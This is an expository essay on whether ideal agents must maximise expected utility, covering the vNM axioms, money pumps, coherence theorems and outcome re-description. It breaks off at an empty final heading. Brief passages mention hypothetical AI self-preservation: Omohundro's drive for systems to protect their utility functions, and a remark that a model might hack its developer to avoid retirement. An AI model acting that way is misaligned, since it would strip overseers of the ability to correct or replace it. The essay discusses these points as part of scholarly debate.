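# What a genuine counterexample to expected-utility maximisation as ideal agency would need to demonstrate

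## What does the claim say, and what would count against it?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in economics and decision theory, of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. An agent that follows it assigns a number, a utility, to each possible result. For each option, it averages the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and it takes the option with the highest average. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern foundation in the 1940s, and philosophers and AI researchers later adopted it. Many writers on agency go further than recommending the theory and hold that any ideally capable agent, whatever it wants, must act as if it were maximising expected utility. Others have proposed designs for agents that do not, and offer them as counterexamples. Whether such a design is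 a counterexample depends on what the claim means, and its defenders have meant at least three different things by it.

### Outcomes, lotteries and a small gamble

An outcome is a result that the agent may care about, and the outcome space is the set of all outcomes. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) includes everything the agent cares about in the description of a final outcome, while other writers use coarser descriptions, such as what the agent owns at the end. An outcome can also be a complete history of the world, including the agent's own acts. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as an even chance of an orange or a plum. Preferences rank lotteries. L ≽ M means that the agent ranks L at least as high as M, L ≻ M that it ranks L strictly higher, and L ∼ M that it is indifferent between them.

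Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) for Arbital, a website of explanatory essays on mathematics and AI. He imagines someone who values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. If an apple has a utility of 1, an orange has 2, a plum has 0.5 and getting nothing has 0. Somebody offers this person a coin flip in exchange for one apple, with an orange on heads and a plum on tails. The expected utility of the flip is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, more than the 1 from keeping the apple, so an expected-utility (EU) maximiser trades. If tails gives nothing, the expected utility is 1 and the agent is indifferent. Utilities measure how much the agent wants each thing, and they need not track money. A person can care far more about a first million dollars than about a second and still be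 an EU maximiser.

### The four axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with a ranking of lotteries and didn't assume any utilities. They showed that if the ranking meets four conditions, utilities can be assigned to the outcomes so that lotteries with higher expected utility rank higher.

Completeness requires that for any two lotteries L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. An agent violates this if it has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that remains when one option is slightly improved. For example, someone might have no preference between a career as a doctor and a career as a violinist, and still have none after the hospital adds a hundred dollars to the salary. If she had been indifferent, the extra hundred dollars would have made her prefer the career as a doctor.

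Transitivity requires that if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Gustafsson's coffee drinker violates it with seemingly harmless preferences. He cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when he tastes no difference he prefers less sugar. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he has a sweet tooth. So he prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

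Under the independence axiom, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every probability p above 0 and up to 1. Here pL + (1 − p)N is a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. Whatever two gambles have in common should not affect which one the agent prefers.

Continuity requires that if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, give pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N. This means a small enough change in probability does not reverse a strict preference. A person who would refuse an extra apple if it came with any risk of death, however tiny, violates continuity.

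Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey addressed to mathematicians, gives the theorem for a finite outcome space Ω. If a ranking satisfies all four axioms, there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability of outcome ω under L and the sums run over all outcomes in Ω. The function is unique up to replacing u by au + b with a > 0, so doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, changes no choice. The converse holds as well: every EU maximiser in this sense satisfies the four axioms.

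The utilities in the fruit example come from the agent's preferences over gambles. The best outcome is the orange and the worst is nothing. Given the axioms, each outcome in between has some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble that yields the orange with probability p and nothing otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. The apple gets 0.5 and the plum 0.25, which are the earlier figures divided by two. By independence, the agent is also indifferent when each prize in a lottery is replaced with its matching orange-or-nothing gamble. Every lottery then reduces to a single overall chance of an orange, which is its expected utility. The coin flip above is worth a 62.5 per cent chance of an orange and the apple a 50 per cent chance. The agent prefers the higher chance and so, by transitivity, prefers the original lottery with the higher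 expected utility.

### Acting as if

The theorem is about the pattern of an agent's preferences, not how the agent arrives at them. Arbital gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants to save as many lives as he can. He can buy a dialysis machine for $100,000 and save three people, pay $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one, or spend $10,000 on hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected hundred. If no other way of spending the same money would save more people, an observer can describe his choices with a single price per life, apart from complications when an option costs more than he has left. Robert may have no such price in mind, and may think it indecent to name one. The price also need not be unique. If he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 a life, refuses everything above $600,000, and has no options in between,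 any price between those two figures describes his choices equally well.

The same is true of artificial agents. A neural network or a committee of small programs could satisfy the four axioms without storing a utility anywhere, so finding no utility function inside a design does not refute the claim. A commenter on *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes the view that EU maximisation approximately describes powerful agents from the view that an AI system will have an explicit utility function from the moment it is turned on. Conversely, a program that does multiply utilities by probabilities may still choose inconsistently because it runs out of time. Levine regards the amount of computation required as a serious drawback of the classical picture, since updating beliefs exactly is very demanding and the space of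 possible futures grows exponentially.

### A norm, a prediction and a limit

Gustafsson defends a norm about what rational preferences have to be like. He argues for the axioms with money pumps, which are series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it could have kept. On his account, a kind of preference is irrational if an otherwise rational agent with that preference would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole decision problem in advance. He finds compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and a strict-preference form of independence, but for continuity he has only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument".

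A description of one possible agent would be enough to refute the norm, so long as the agent's preferences break an axiom and nothing about it is irrational. Nobody would have to build it. The second condition is the harder one to establish. Gustafsson needs just one situation in which the agent loses, so a challenger has to deal with all such situations, including the ones nobody has thought of yet. No survey of how people or machines actually choose could settle the matter either way.

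In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) began with a weakness in the older arguments, which is that an AI system that came about in some complicated way has no particular reason to obey a list of axioms. He thought a stronger argument would show that violating the axioms harms the system. He therefore recast violations as vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up the system's resources (space, time, matter and usable energy) with no benefit from the system's own point of view. A system that understands and can rewrite itself has an incentive to remove every vulnerability it discovers. Omohundro argued that a system with none left must behave as a rational economic agent, and he predicted that this would happen whether the designers started from neural networks, theorem-provers or anything else.

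The talk also explains why people are a poor test of the claim. Omohundro once watched a bird attack its reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours at a time, every day for a month. Evolution removes such behaviour only when the situation that triggers it arises often, and birds did not evolve around car bumpers. A self-improving system can look for its own weaknesses before they do it any harm. Omohundro therefore expected the economists' model to describe AI systems much better than it describes people.

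His papers predict the internal structure of AI systems as well as their behaviour. According to the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), systems converge on an architecture that derives from von Neumann's work, and according to the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), they "clarify their goals and represent them as economic utility functions". An advanced system that chose consistently but contained no such representation would count against this prediction, but not against the prediction that systems will merely behave as if they maximised expected utility. The philosopher Adam Bales examines the argument for this as-if prediction about artificial general intelligence in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*

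Omohundro's drives are tendencies that hold "unless explicitly counteracted", so neither a thought experiment nor a single unusual machine can refute his prediction. According to the abstract posted by his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), "almost all systems" protect their utility functions, though some exceptional ones will want to modify theirs. The damaging evidence would be a series of highly capable, self-improving systems, trained for ordinary purposes, that remain non-EU agents even though no designer tried to keep them that way.

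Levine's restatement of September 2026 is more guarded than Omohundro's. He argues that an agent with cyclic preferences pays to trade its way around the cycle and ends up poorer, so competition "may therefore select for agents that are well modeled as maximizing an objective". He adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant method of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, but warns in a note that trained agents often do not adopt that reward as their goal. He also presents a rival model from neuroscience, which treats an agent as a predictor that acts to make its observations match a target distribution and also directly values learning about the hidden state of the world. How much an agent expects to learn depends on the whole distribution of possibilities, and cannot be computed by scoring each observation separately and averaging the scores. Such an agent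 is therefore not, in general, an EU maximiser over its observations. Levine presents the extra term as a substitute for full planning that needs less computation, which suggests that agents with limited computing power are a reasonable place to look for counterexamples.

Yudkowsky's version concerns the limit of strong optimisation. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues roughly that violating the axioms means behaving worse than some available alternative. Strong, general optimisation tends to remove such behaviour wherever the better alternative takes little compute to find, and it matters little whether the pressure comes from programmers, training or the agent itself. A sufficiently advanced agent can find and fix any violation simple enough for a human to foresee, so people should not expect to be able to name in advance a large violation that such an agent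 will commit.

The conclusion is deliberately about how the agent appears to humans. Perfect coherence requires more computing power than any finite agent has, and Arbital gives an example. Let A be a theorem and B a lemma that helps to prove it. An agent asked for the probability of A may give a lower figure than it gives a moment later for A and B together, because the mention of B pointed it towards a proof. No coherent set of probabilities allows that. The claim is that errors of this sort will become too small or too subtle for people to predict.

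Yudkowsky thinks it highly probable that some architectures escape the argument, because the space of possible minds is large. He also allows that something better than probability theory and decision theory may exist, undiscovered. And a system might become powerful by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware, with no chance to improve itself, in which case the optimisation would never have been strong or general enough for the argument to apply. A capable agent that plainly violates the axioms would therefore not necessarily refute the claim about the limit. He does name findings that would count against it. One is a form of optimisation strong enough to produce a very advanced agent but certain to miss some particular violation, provided that the agent's own efforts at self-improvement miss it too. Another is a predictable class of violations that do the agent no damage at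 all, so that removing them would not be worth even a little computation. In both cases the evidence must concern which violations persist as optimisation gets stronger.

### Why human violations do not settle it

People routinely violate the axioms. In Arbital's adaptation of the best-known experiment, the Allais paradox, most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. When the choice is instead between a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, most prefer the latter. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 u($5m). The second requires 0.45 u($5m) > 0.5 u($1m), or equivalently 0.9 u($5m) > u($1m). No utility function over sums of money satisfies both. Together, the preferences violate the independence axiom, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 50 per cent chance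 of getting nothing mixed into each.

Defenders of all three versions can easily answer those who thought, when the result was new, that the axioms might be wrong. An Allais chooser is no more evidence against a norm than a clerk who adds incorrectly is evidence against arithmetic. Omohundro expects humans to be irrational, at least in situations that were rare during our evolution, and expects self-improvement to remove the irrationality. And nobody thinks humans are near the limit of optimisation. A counterexample to a claim about ideal agents needs a violation that is not a mistake, meaning one that the agent would keep even with more intelligence, more time to think and the power to change itself.

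### Can anything refute it?

A defender can give the same reply to any violation, by calling it a defect of the violator. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pressed Yudkowsky on this in a long text conversation in 2021. When he asked what a utility function is defined over, in a human being for instance, Yudkowsky answered that understanding the concept takes homework. The homework is to look at agents whose choices allegedly cannot fit expected utility, work out how to pump money from them or offer them money that they would pass up, and do this "a few dozen times". Ngo suggested an agent whose sense of honour leads it to turn money down, and remarked that people often do not see concepts like honour as means to an end. Yudkowsky called that a defect in people's awareness of their own goal-directed structure, not a departure from it.

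Ngo wanted successful predictions from the theory. In their published exchange, Yudkowsky replies that these are rare because people had already noticed a shallower form of everything deep that the theory predicts. For example, they know that they want some things more than others, and that someone stopped by a regulation from making money in one way will look for another. He did offer one prediction about AI. If a large undifferentiated network is trained until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to weigh the aspects of outcomes and the possible paths to them, and "by default, usually, roughly" multiply the two to divide limited resources among conflicting plans. Ngo was not satisfied. He found it a serious omission that a theory of intelligent agency had made no novel predictions about natural selection or human beings, the only two major examples of general intelligence at work.

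Readers who replied to the transcript took up the complaint, and one tried to supply a prediction about bacteria. Cells can often convert one chemical into another and back again, and running both reactions at once wastes energy. If cells use their resources efficiently, an observer should be able to assign a value to each chemical such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If a cell broke this pattern, the commenter expected biologists to discover that the waste served some purpose nobody had understood. Another reader objected that the theory would then survive even when its prediction failed, and asked which part of it an observation could overturn. The answer was that an anomaly found to serve no purpose after proper investigation would count very heavily against expected utility. Such an observation would refute the claim for cells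 but not for advanced agents, and it is hard to establish in practice that an anomaly serves no purpose.

The complaint applies more to the prediction than to Yudkowsky's homework or Gustafsson's norm. Both of those would fail if somebody presented an agent that breaks an axiom but can't be pumped. The prediction is much harder to refute, because "by default, usually, roughly" can allow many exceptions before anyone has to call it false. Yudkowsky himself did not claim to be certain of it. He told Ngo that if this had been thermodynamics, he would simply have said that nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine, and the debate would have been over.

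An agent's choices can test the claim only if the outcome space is fixed before they are observed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. Someone who can redefine the outcomes after seeing the choices can therefore make any behaviour fit the claim. It is also disputed whether existing theorems establish the claim at all. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denies that they do.

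Some critics have rejected the claim without an agreed test for it. A LessWrong post of December 2022, whose author said they were unsure, denied that expected-utility maximisation is the limit or the idealised form of agency. It argued that humans are capable without being EU maximisers, and that reinforcement learning seems to instil values that switch on and off with context. Both points bear on the prediction. The post also argued that agents made up of several subagents can resist exploitation even though no single utility function describes them. If this holds up, it threatens the norm and the limit too. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a later post in the same vein, suggests that strongly coherent goals may be "anti-natural" to general intelligence.

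In 2025 a commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* wrote that agents such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to meet the conditions under which the theory predicts trouble, yet nobody expected that model to hack its developer to avoid retirement. This is evidence against agents quickly becoming single-minded maximisers. It is weaker evidence about how agents behave in the limit, because the model does not rewrite itself, and Arbital had already made an exception for that sort of case.

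To count against more than one version of the claim, a design must rule out the replies that defenders already have, which means meeting four conditions. The agent must be unexploitable, so that no series of trades it can foresee leaves it with less than it could have kept. It must be stable under self-modification, so that by its own present standards it would keep its decision rule even if it could replace it. It must be competitive, doing as well as an EU maximiser with the same information, computation and starting resources, by a measure that both sides fix in advance. Finally, its departure from EU maximisation must be more than a matter of wording, so its proponent must state an outcome space before the test, and no utility function over that space may account for the agent's preferences.

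## Do existing theorems already rule a counterexample out?

A theorem would rule out a counterexample if it showed that every non-EU agent will, in some situation, play a dominated strategy, which is a course of action worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. No design could then be both unexploitable and a real departure from EU maximisation. Many writers on AI have assumed that such theorems exist. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* borrows Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and who will waste a lot of money on taxis. It then suggests that any agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering of preferences must be playing dominated strategies.

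In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that none of the theorems these writers cite shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to play dominated strategies.

### What the cited theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not imply that an agent loses anything by violating an axiom. Leonard Savage's theorem goes further by deriving probabilities as well as utilities from the agent's preferences, instead of taking the probabilities as given. The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem does something similar for preferences among propositions, which can include propositions about the agent's own acts. Both theorems have the same form as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and neither implies that violating the axioms leads to a loss.

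Cox's theorem is about beliefs, not preferences. If an agent's degrees of belief obey certain rules, they have the structure of probabilities.

Dutch book arguments do involve losses. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident that it will not. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry. He spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. A bookmaker can find a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss if and only if the agent's degrees of belief violate the probability axioms. A companion result extends this to agents that revise their beliefs by any rule other than conditionalisation, the standard way of updating probabilities on new evidence. But these results restrict only the agent's beliefs, and an Allais chooser can have coherent probabilities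 and still violate independence.

Thornley traces the general claim to Omohundro, whose 2007 paper on self-improving AI presents a version of the expected-utility theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Thornley finds two gaps in the derivation. First, Omohundro leaves out completeness, and so mistakes an absence of cycles for transitivity. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, its preferences contain no cycle to exploit, yet they are not transitive and do not rank all three options. Second, Omohundro ignores continuity. For gambles, he relies on a 1987 paper by Green, which assumes every axiom except independence and offers "only a qualified bolstering" of the argument for independence.

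### The complete class theorem

One cited result does connect dominated strategies with expected utility. Abraham Wald proved the original version in statistics in the 1940s, and a small example illustrates most of the idea.

The world is in state 1 or state 2, and the agent does not know which. A policy written (4, 0) yields a utility of 4 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The agent can choose (4, 0), (0, 4) or (3, 2), or let a random device choose among them. None of the three is dominated. Let p be the probability of state 1. The expected utilities are then 4p, 4 − 4p, and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. The third policy does at least as well as the first when 2 + p ≥ 4p, or p ≤ 2/3, and at least as well as the second when 2 + p ≥ 4 − 4p, or p ≥ 2/5. So (3, 2) is best when p is between 2/5 and 2/3, (4, 0) is best when p is higher, and (0, 4) is best when p is lower. Whichever of the three the agent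 picks, an observer can find probabilities that make it the choice of an EU maximiser.

If we replace (3, 2) with (1.5, 1.5), the new policy has an expected utility of 1.5 whatever p is. The larger of 4p and 4 − 4p is always at least 2, so the new policy doesn't maximise expected utility for any p. A fair coin toss between the other two policies dominates it, because the toss has an expected utility of 2 in each state. Neither of those policies dominates it alone, since each does worse in one of the states.

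Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, proves the general result for any finite number of states, using losses where the example uses gains. Each policy is a point with one coordinate per state. Since the agent may randomise, the available points form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. If a policy x is undominated, this set does not overlap with the set of points that are better than x in every state. The separating hyperplane theorem then gives a flat boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions, that passes through x and separates the two sets. The boundary's slope gives each state a non-negative weight. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are probabilities under which x has the highest expected utility. In the example, the limits of 2/5 and 2/3 are the slopes of the two edges that meet at (3, 2), expressed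 as probabilities.

Every undominated policy is therefore best for some probabilities. The converse can fail, because an agent that gives state 2 zero probability would be content with (4, 0) even if (4, 1) were available. If the agent has finitely many policies to randomise over, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that are all above zero. With infinitely many, Chaganty requires the set of points to have an undominated edge and to include it. Otherwise every policy might be dominated by a slightly better one.

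The 4 in (4, 0) is a utility, so the agent must already rank the possible results completely and transitively. An agent with a preferential gap between two results cannot assign a utility to each, because equal utilities would mean indifference and unequal utilities would mean a preference.

Valuing the coin toss at 2 assumes that the agent already judges known risks by their expected utility, since in each state the toss yields 4 or 0 with equal chances. An agent that judges a gamble by its worst possible result would value the toss at 0 and keep (1.5, 1.5), and would not think it had lost anything. So the theorem supplies probabilities for an agent that already maximises expected utility when the chances are known, but it cannot show that an agent has to treat known chances that way.

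### Attempts to supply the missing premises

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley by offering to complete the argument for him. If an agent has cyclic preferences, Yudkowsky will charge it a penny for each trade around the cycle. If the agent cannot compare two goods, he will swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle, since the agent has no preference that would give it grounds to object. He concludes that this argument, together with the complete class theorem, gives at least one coherence theorem.

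Thornley replied that the penny trades rule out cycles, but not every failure of transitivity. Thornley also argued that an agent with preferential gaps can protect itself against the swaps by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down.

Other readers worked on the first of these. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, it pays a dollar to exchange C for B and another to exchange B for A. It then accepts C and a dollar in return for A, so it ends up with C again and one dollar less. Thornley agreed, but said that this fails if the agent has a preferential gap between A and C, because an extra dollar may not be enough to make it prefer C. Someone then proposed offering this agent A or C for nothing and, if it took C, selling it B for a penny and then A for another. Thornley answered that an agent able to foresee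 these offers would realise that taking C leads to A minus two pennies, and would take A at once.

The reader then supposed that A costs a penny at the first step. The agent pays, because A minus one penny is better than A minus two. Yet when A and C are both free and no trades follow, it sometimes takes C. It looks as though the agent is paying to have fewer options. Thornley agreed that this was weird and was inclined to call it irrational, but he denied that it was dominated, because in neither game does the agent settle for something it likes less than another available option. He still thought it fair to assume, in an argument about rationality, that the agent foresees every offer, but he had become less sure of that assumption when predicting what AI systems will do. He conceded that there may therefore be some reason to expect advanced systems to have transitive preferences.

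Yudkowsky also objected that Thornley's way of avoiding the theorem would work equally well for a rock, which has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can be treated as an agent that is indifferent between all options, which is a complete ranking. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to a slightly worse A− and has a gap between B and each of them. The proof of the theorem cannot start for this agent, because it needs a utility function to define points, the points to define a boundary, and the boundary to derive probabilities. Yudkowsky wanted to see what such an agent would do, and added that an agent is also dominated when it passes up free money. One commenter thought the obvious cases did not support him. An agent that cannot compare an apple with a banana need not refuse a banana plus $10,000 for its apple. It has a range of prices within which it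 does not trade, much as a dealer buys at one price and sells at a higher one.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Thornley was attacking a view nobody held. He argued that a very powerful AI could satisfy the axioms everywhere except in one trivial matter that never comes up. Strictly speaking, it would have no utility function, but this wouldn't affect any argument about its dangers. He challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Another reader suggested a system for which a complete ranking would take too much computation, one that copies the incomplete values of humans, and one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar circumstances. Thornley replied that he was denying a much weaker claim than Habryka supposed, namely that every non-EU agent plays a dominated strategy in at least one situation, however rare.

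Another objection was that decision theory concerns only external behaviour. Charlie Steiner pointed out that an agent which remembers its choices and sticks to them will look to an observer as if its preferences were complete. Thornley answered a similar comment with the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to stop. If it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. Once we specify what counts as an outcome, an observer can detect preferential gaps from behaviour too.

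Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Thornley about the mathematics but disagreed that anybody had made a serious mistake. An agent with complete and transitive preferences that does not maximise expected utility is liable to play dominated strategies. He argued that people who describe a theorem in English always leave out some of its assumptions, and that leaving these out was harmless. To show that theorems of this general kind exist, he proved one. An agent states what it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. Suppose that no circular series of moves loses it money overall. If it would pay to move from world A to world B and from B to C, it must then demand money to move from C back to A, because otherwise the three moves would be a money pump. Shah noted that completeness is built into this set-up, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds.

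Thornley accepted that this was a theorem, but one about cycles and not about expected utility. He thought the missing premises mattered, since completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish. He is right, at least about counterexamples, because agents with preferential gaps are among the main candidates, and a theorem that assumes there are no gaps cannot exclude them. Shah's own view of AI risk does not depend on the theorems. He holds that one must argue separately that AI systems will be goal-directed.

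### Powerful agents and approximate coherence

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who finds coherence arguments useful, wrote in 2024 that Thornley's arguments were "not quite right in a few ways", but he agreed that no classic theorem shows that a powerful agent must be an EU maximiser. Each theorem assumes properties that a powerful agent does not obviously have. Proving the stronger result would first require a mathematical definition of a powerful agent, and Wentworth's best suggestion was an agent that pushes the world into a relatively small number of states. He also knew of no theorem about approximate coherence, and thought this was because nobody had done the work. This is a serious gap, because any real agent will avoid dominated strategies only approximately.

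Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) uses a game to illustrate what he has in mind. A player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it using four operations. The score depends only on the final number. The value of a number at a given turn is the best score the player can still reach from it. From 23 the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the value of 23 at turn five must equal the highest value among those four numbers at turn six. Such equations hold whatever the final scores are. An agent that acts on stored values that violate them is not maximising any utility function over final numbers. Wentworth acknowledges that the post covers neither probability nor approximation.

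A few months later, *A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proved a theorem about behaviour. It assumes that actions have deterministic results, that the agent sees the whole state of the world, and that only the final state has value. If an agent with an optimal policy sometimes ends in X when it could have reached Y, and sometimes in Y when it could have reached X, then X and Y must be equally valuable to it. When inconsistencies of this kind link all the final states in a chain, the policy is optimal only for an agent that values every final state equally. One example is a policy of always staying put in a world where every state is reachable at every step. The proof involves no trades or adversary, which answers the common objection that nobody pumps money from AI systems.

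However, the theorem assumes from the start that final states have numerical values, as a commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* objected. Another pointed out that the theorem is empty if the agent always begins in the same place and no two paths lead to the same state, because every path is then the best way to reach its final state. Wentworth agreed that this was technically correct. The theorem also handles preferential gaps poorly. If an agent wavers between X and Y, and wavers equally between Y and an improved X, all three must have the same value, so the values don't capture the agent's consistent preference for the improved X over the original.

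Wentworth and Lorell add that their result extends to policies whose value is within a small amount ε of the best possible. Inconsistent choices between X and Y then imply that the values of X and Y differ by at most about ε, though the errors may add up over the steps.

For gambles, Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, have since proved more. If an agent is indifferent between two lotteries, exact independence requires it to stay indifferent when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Chambers and Echenique let the two proportions differ by less than ε. They show that a utility describing the agent's actual preferences then differs from an ordinary expected utility by less than n²ε on every lottery, where n is the number of possible prizes and both utilities run from 0 to 1. With three prizes and ε = 0.01, the difference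 is below 0.09. With ten prizes and the same ε, the bound is 1, the length of the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. A second theorem, which relaxes the rule for collapsing two-stage lotteries into one, has a better bound of (k − 1)ε for a lottery with k possible prizes.

The violations can be small, even in a famous case. One version of the Allais paradox offers a choice between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of human choice, favours the $4,000 gamble, where independence would require the $3,000 one. Raising the 25 per cent chance to 27 per cent makes the model favour the $3,000 gamble, which removes the violation in this case.

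Wentworth's remark is therefore out of date on independence. But Chambers and Echenique assume that preferences are exactly complete, transitive and continuous, and they do not relate the size of a violation to how much worse off it leaves the agent. Neither their theorems nor the toy theorem covers preferences that are only nearly complete. The approximate case is the relevant one for existing AI systems. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews tests in which GPT-3.5's choices followed axioms of consistent choice closely but not perfectly, and in which larger language models largely satisfied the expected-utility axioms.

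### Which agents remain

The theorems exclude an agent that will pay to trade round a cycle. They also exclude one that ranks all results and judges known risks by expected utility, but treats unknown states in a way that no probabilities could justify, as the chooser of (1.5, 1.5) does. They do not exclude agents that violate independence when the chances are known, violate continuity, or have preferential gaps.

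Agents with gaps in their preferences are still constrained in how they act, though. One commenter on Thornley's post conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as if it picked a utility function at random before each game and then maximised it. On this account, the agent prefers A to B if all the functions it might pick rank A higher, and has a gap if they disagree. Thornley thought this roughly matched a published theorem.

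Suppose the pairs in the earlier example now stand for apples and bananas, and the agent wants more of each, judges gambles by the average number of each fruit, and has no fixed rate of exchange between them. By the same geometry as before, any undominated choice among (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 2) is best at some rate of exchange, so a single choice cannot show that the agent has no rate. Two choices can show this if, for example, the agent takes (4, 0) on Monday and (0, 4) on Tuesday. No single rate fits both choices, because (3, 2) is better at any rate that makes those two equally good. But if the fruit accumulates, the agent ends up with four of each, when it could have had six apples and four bananas by taking (3, 2) twice. An agent that knew in advance that it would face both choices could avoid this loss only by choosing as if it had a single rate of exchange.

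## When is an agent only a utility maximiser under another description?

The agent that took (4, 0) on Monday and (0, 4) on Tuesday is a non-EU agent only if the outcomes are total amounts of fruit. An observer could say instead that it likes apples on Mondays and bananas on Tuesdays. The outcomes would then include the day each fruit arrives, and a single utility function would fit both choices. Taking (3, 2) twice would no longer be an improvement, because it brings fewer apples on Monday and fewer bananas on Tuesday. Only the observer's list of outcomes has changed. Re-description means enlarging or redrawing the outcome space in this way until an apparent non-EU agent counts as an EU maximiser. Defenders of expected utility can try it on any proposed counterexample, so a challenger needs to know when it is a fair reply.

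### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), supposes that an observer knows an agent's entire policy, meaning the action it would take after any possible history of the world. Define U(h, a) as 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and as 0 otherwise. This policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the agent maximises U. The same construction works for any policy, whether the agent is a robot that twitches on the floor or a chess champion.

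This construction needs a small repair if the world can end early. Suppose the game lasts two steps if the agent follows the policy, but ten if it departs from the policy at the first step. Following the policy throughout earns 2, while departing once and following it afterwards earns 9, so U favours the departure. One remedy is to award nothing at any step after the first departure. A simpler one is to give a utility of 1 to every complete history in which the agent always does what it in fact does, and 0 to all the rest. The agent is then certain of 1 whatever the probabilities, and no alternative can do better.

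There are easier ways to get the same result. Ngo pointed out in 2019 that an agent which values every outcome equally can do anything and still maximise utility. Bales notes that restricting an agent's utilities is not enough to make the theory informative if the observer may choose the agent's beliefs freely. The observer could then say that a man who walks into fast traffic wants very much to live and is certain that the cars will stop.

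This construction does not refute the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, because the theorem concerns rankings of lotteries. Shah explains that in a world without chance the axioms require little more than transitivity, and an observer who watches one history unfold can always rank that history first. Preferences can still violate the axioms, however detailed the outcomes are. Someone who prefers history A to history B, B to C, and C to A has cyclic preferences. The construction shows only that behaviour alone can never prove that someone has such preferences if there is no limit on what can count as an outcome.

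### The fruit trader

In an example from Bales, an agent starts with an apple and pays a penny to exchange it for a banana. It pays a second penny to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. If the outcomes are what the agent holds at the end, it has paid three pennies to end up with an apple again, and its preferences appear to be circular.

The preferences are no longer circular if each outcome includes its date. The agent prefers a banana at time 1 to an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 to a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 to a carrot at time 3. No dated fruit appears in more than one of these comparisons, so they cannot form a cycle. The trades are the best available plan if, for example, a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3 each have a utility of 2, every other dated fruit has a utility of 0, and each penny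 has a utility of 1.

| Trades accepted | Fruit held at times 1, 2 and 3 | Utility of the fruit | Pennies paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | apple, apple, apple | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| First only | banana, banana, banana | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First two | banana, carrot, carrot | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | banana, carrot, apple | 6 | 3 | 3 |

By this measure, the trader does well to pay all three pennies. But the same utilities imply that if the three offers come one step later, at times 2, 3 and 4, the trader should refuse them all and keep its apple, since an apple at time 3 is the only valuable thing still within reach. If it pays to make all three trades again, a defender has to assign it new utilities.

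### The dilemma

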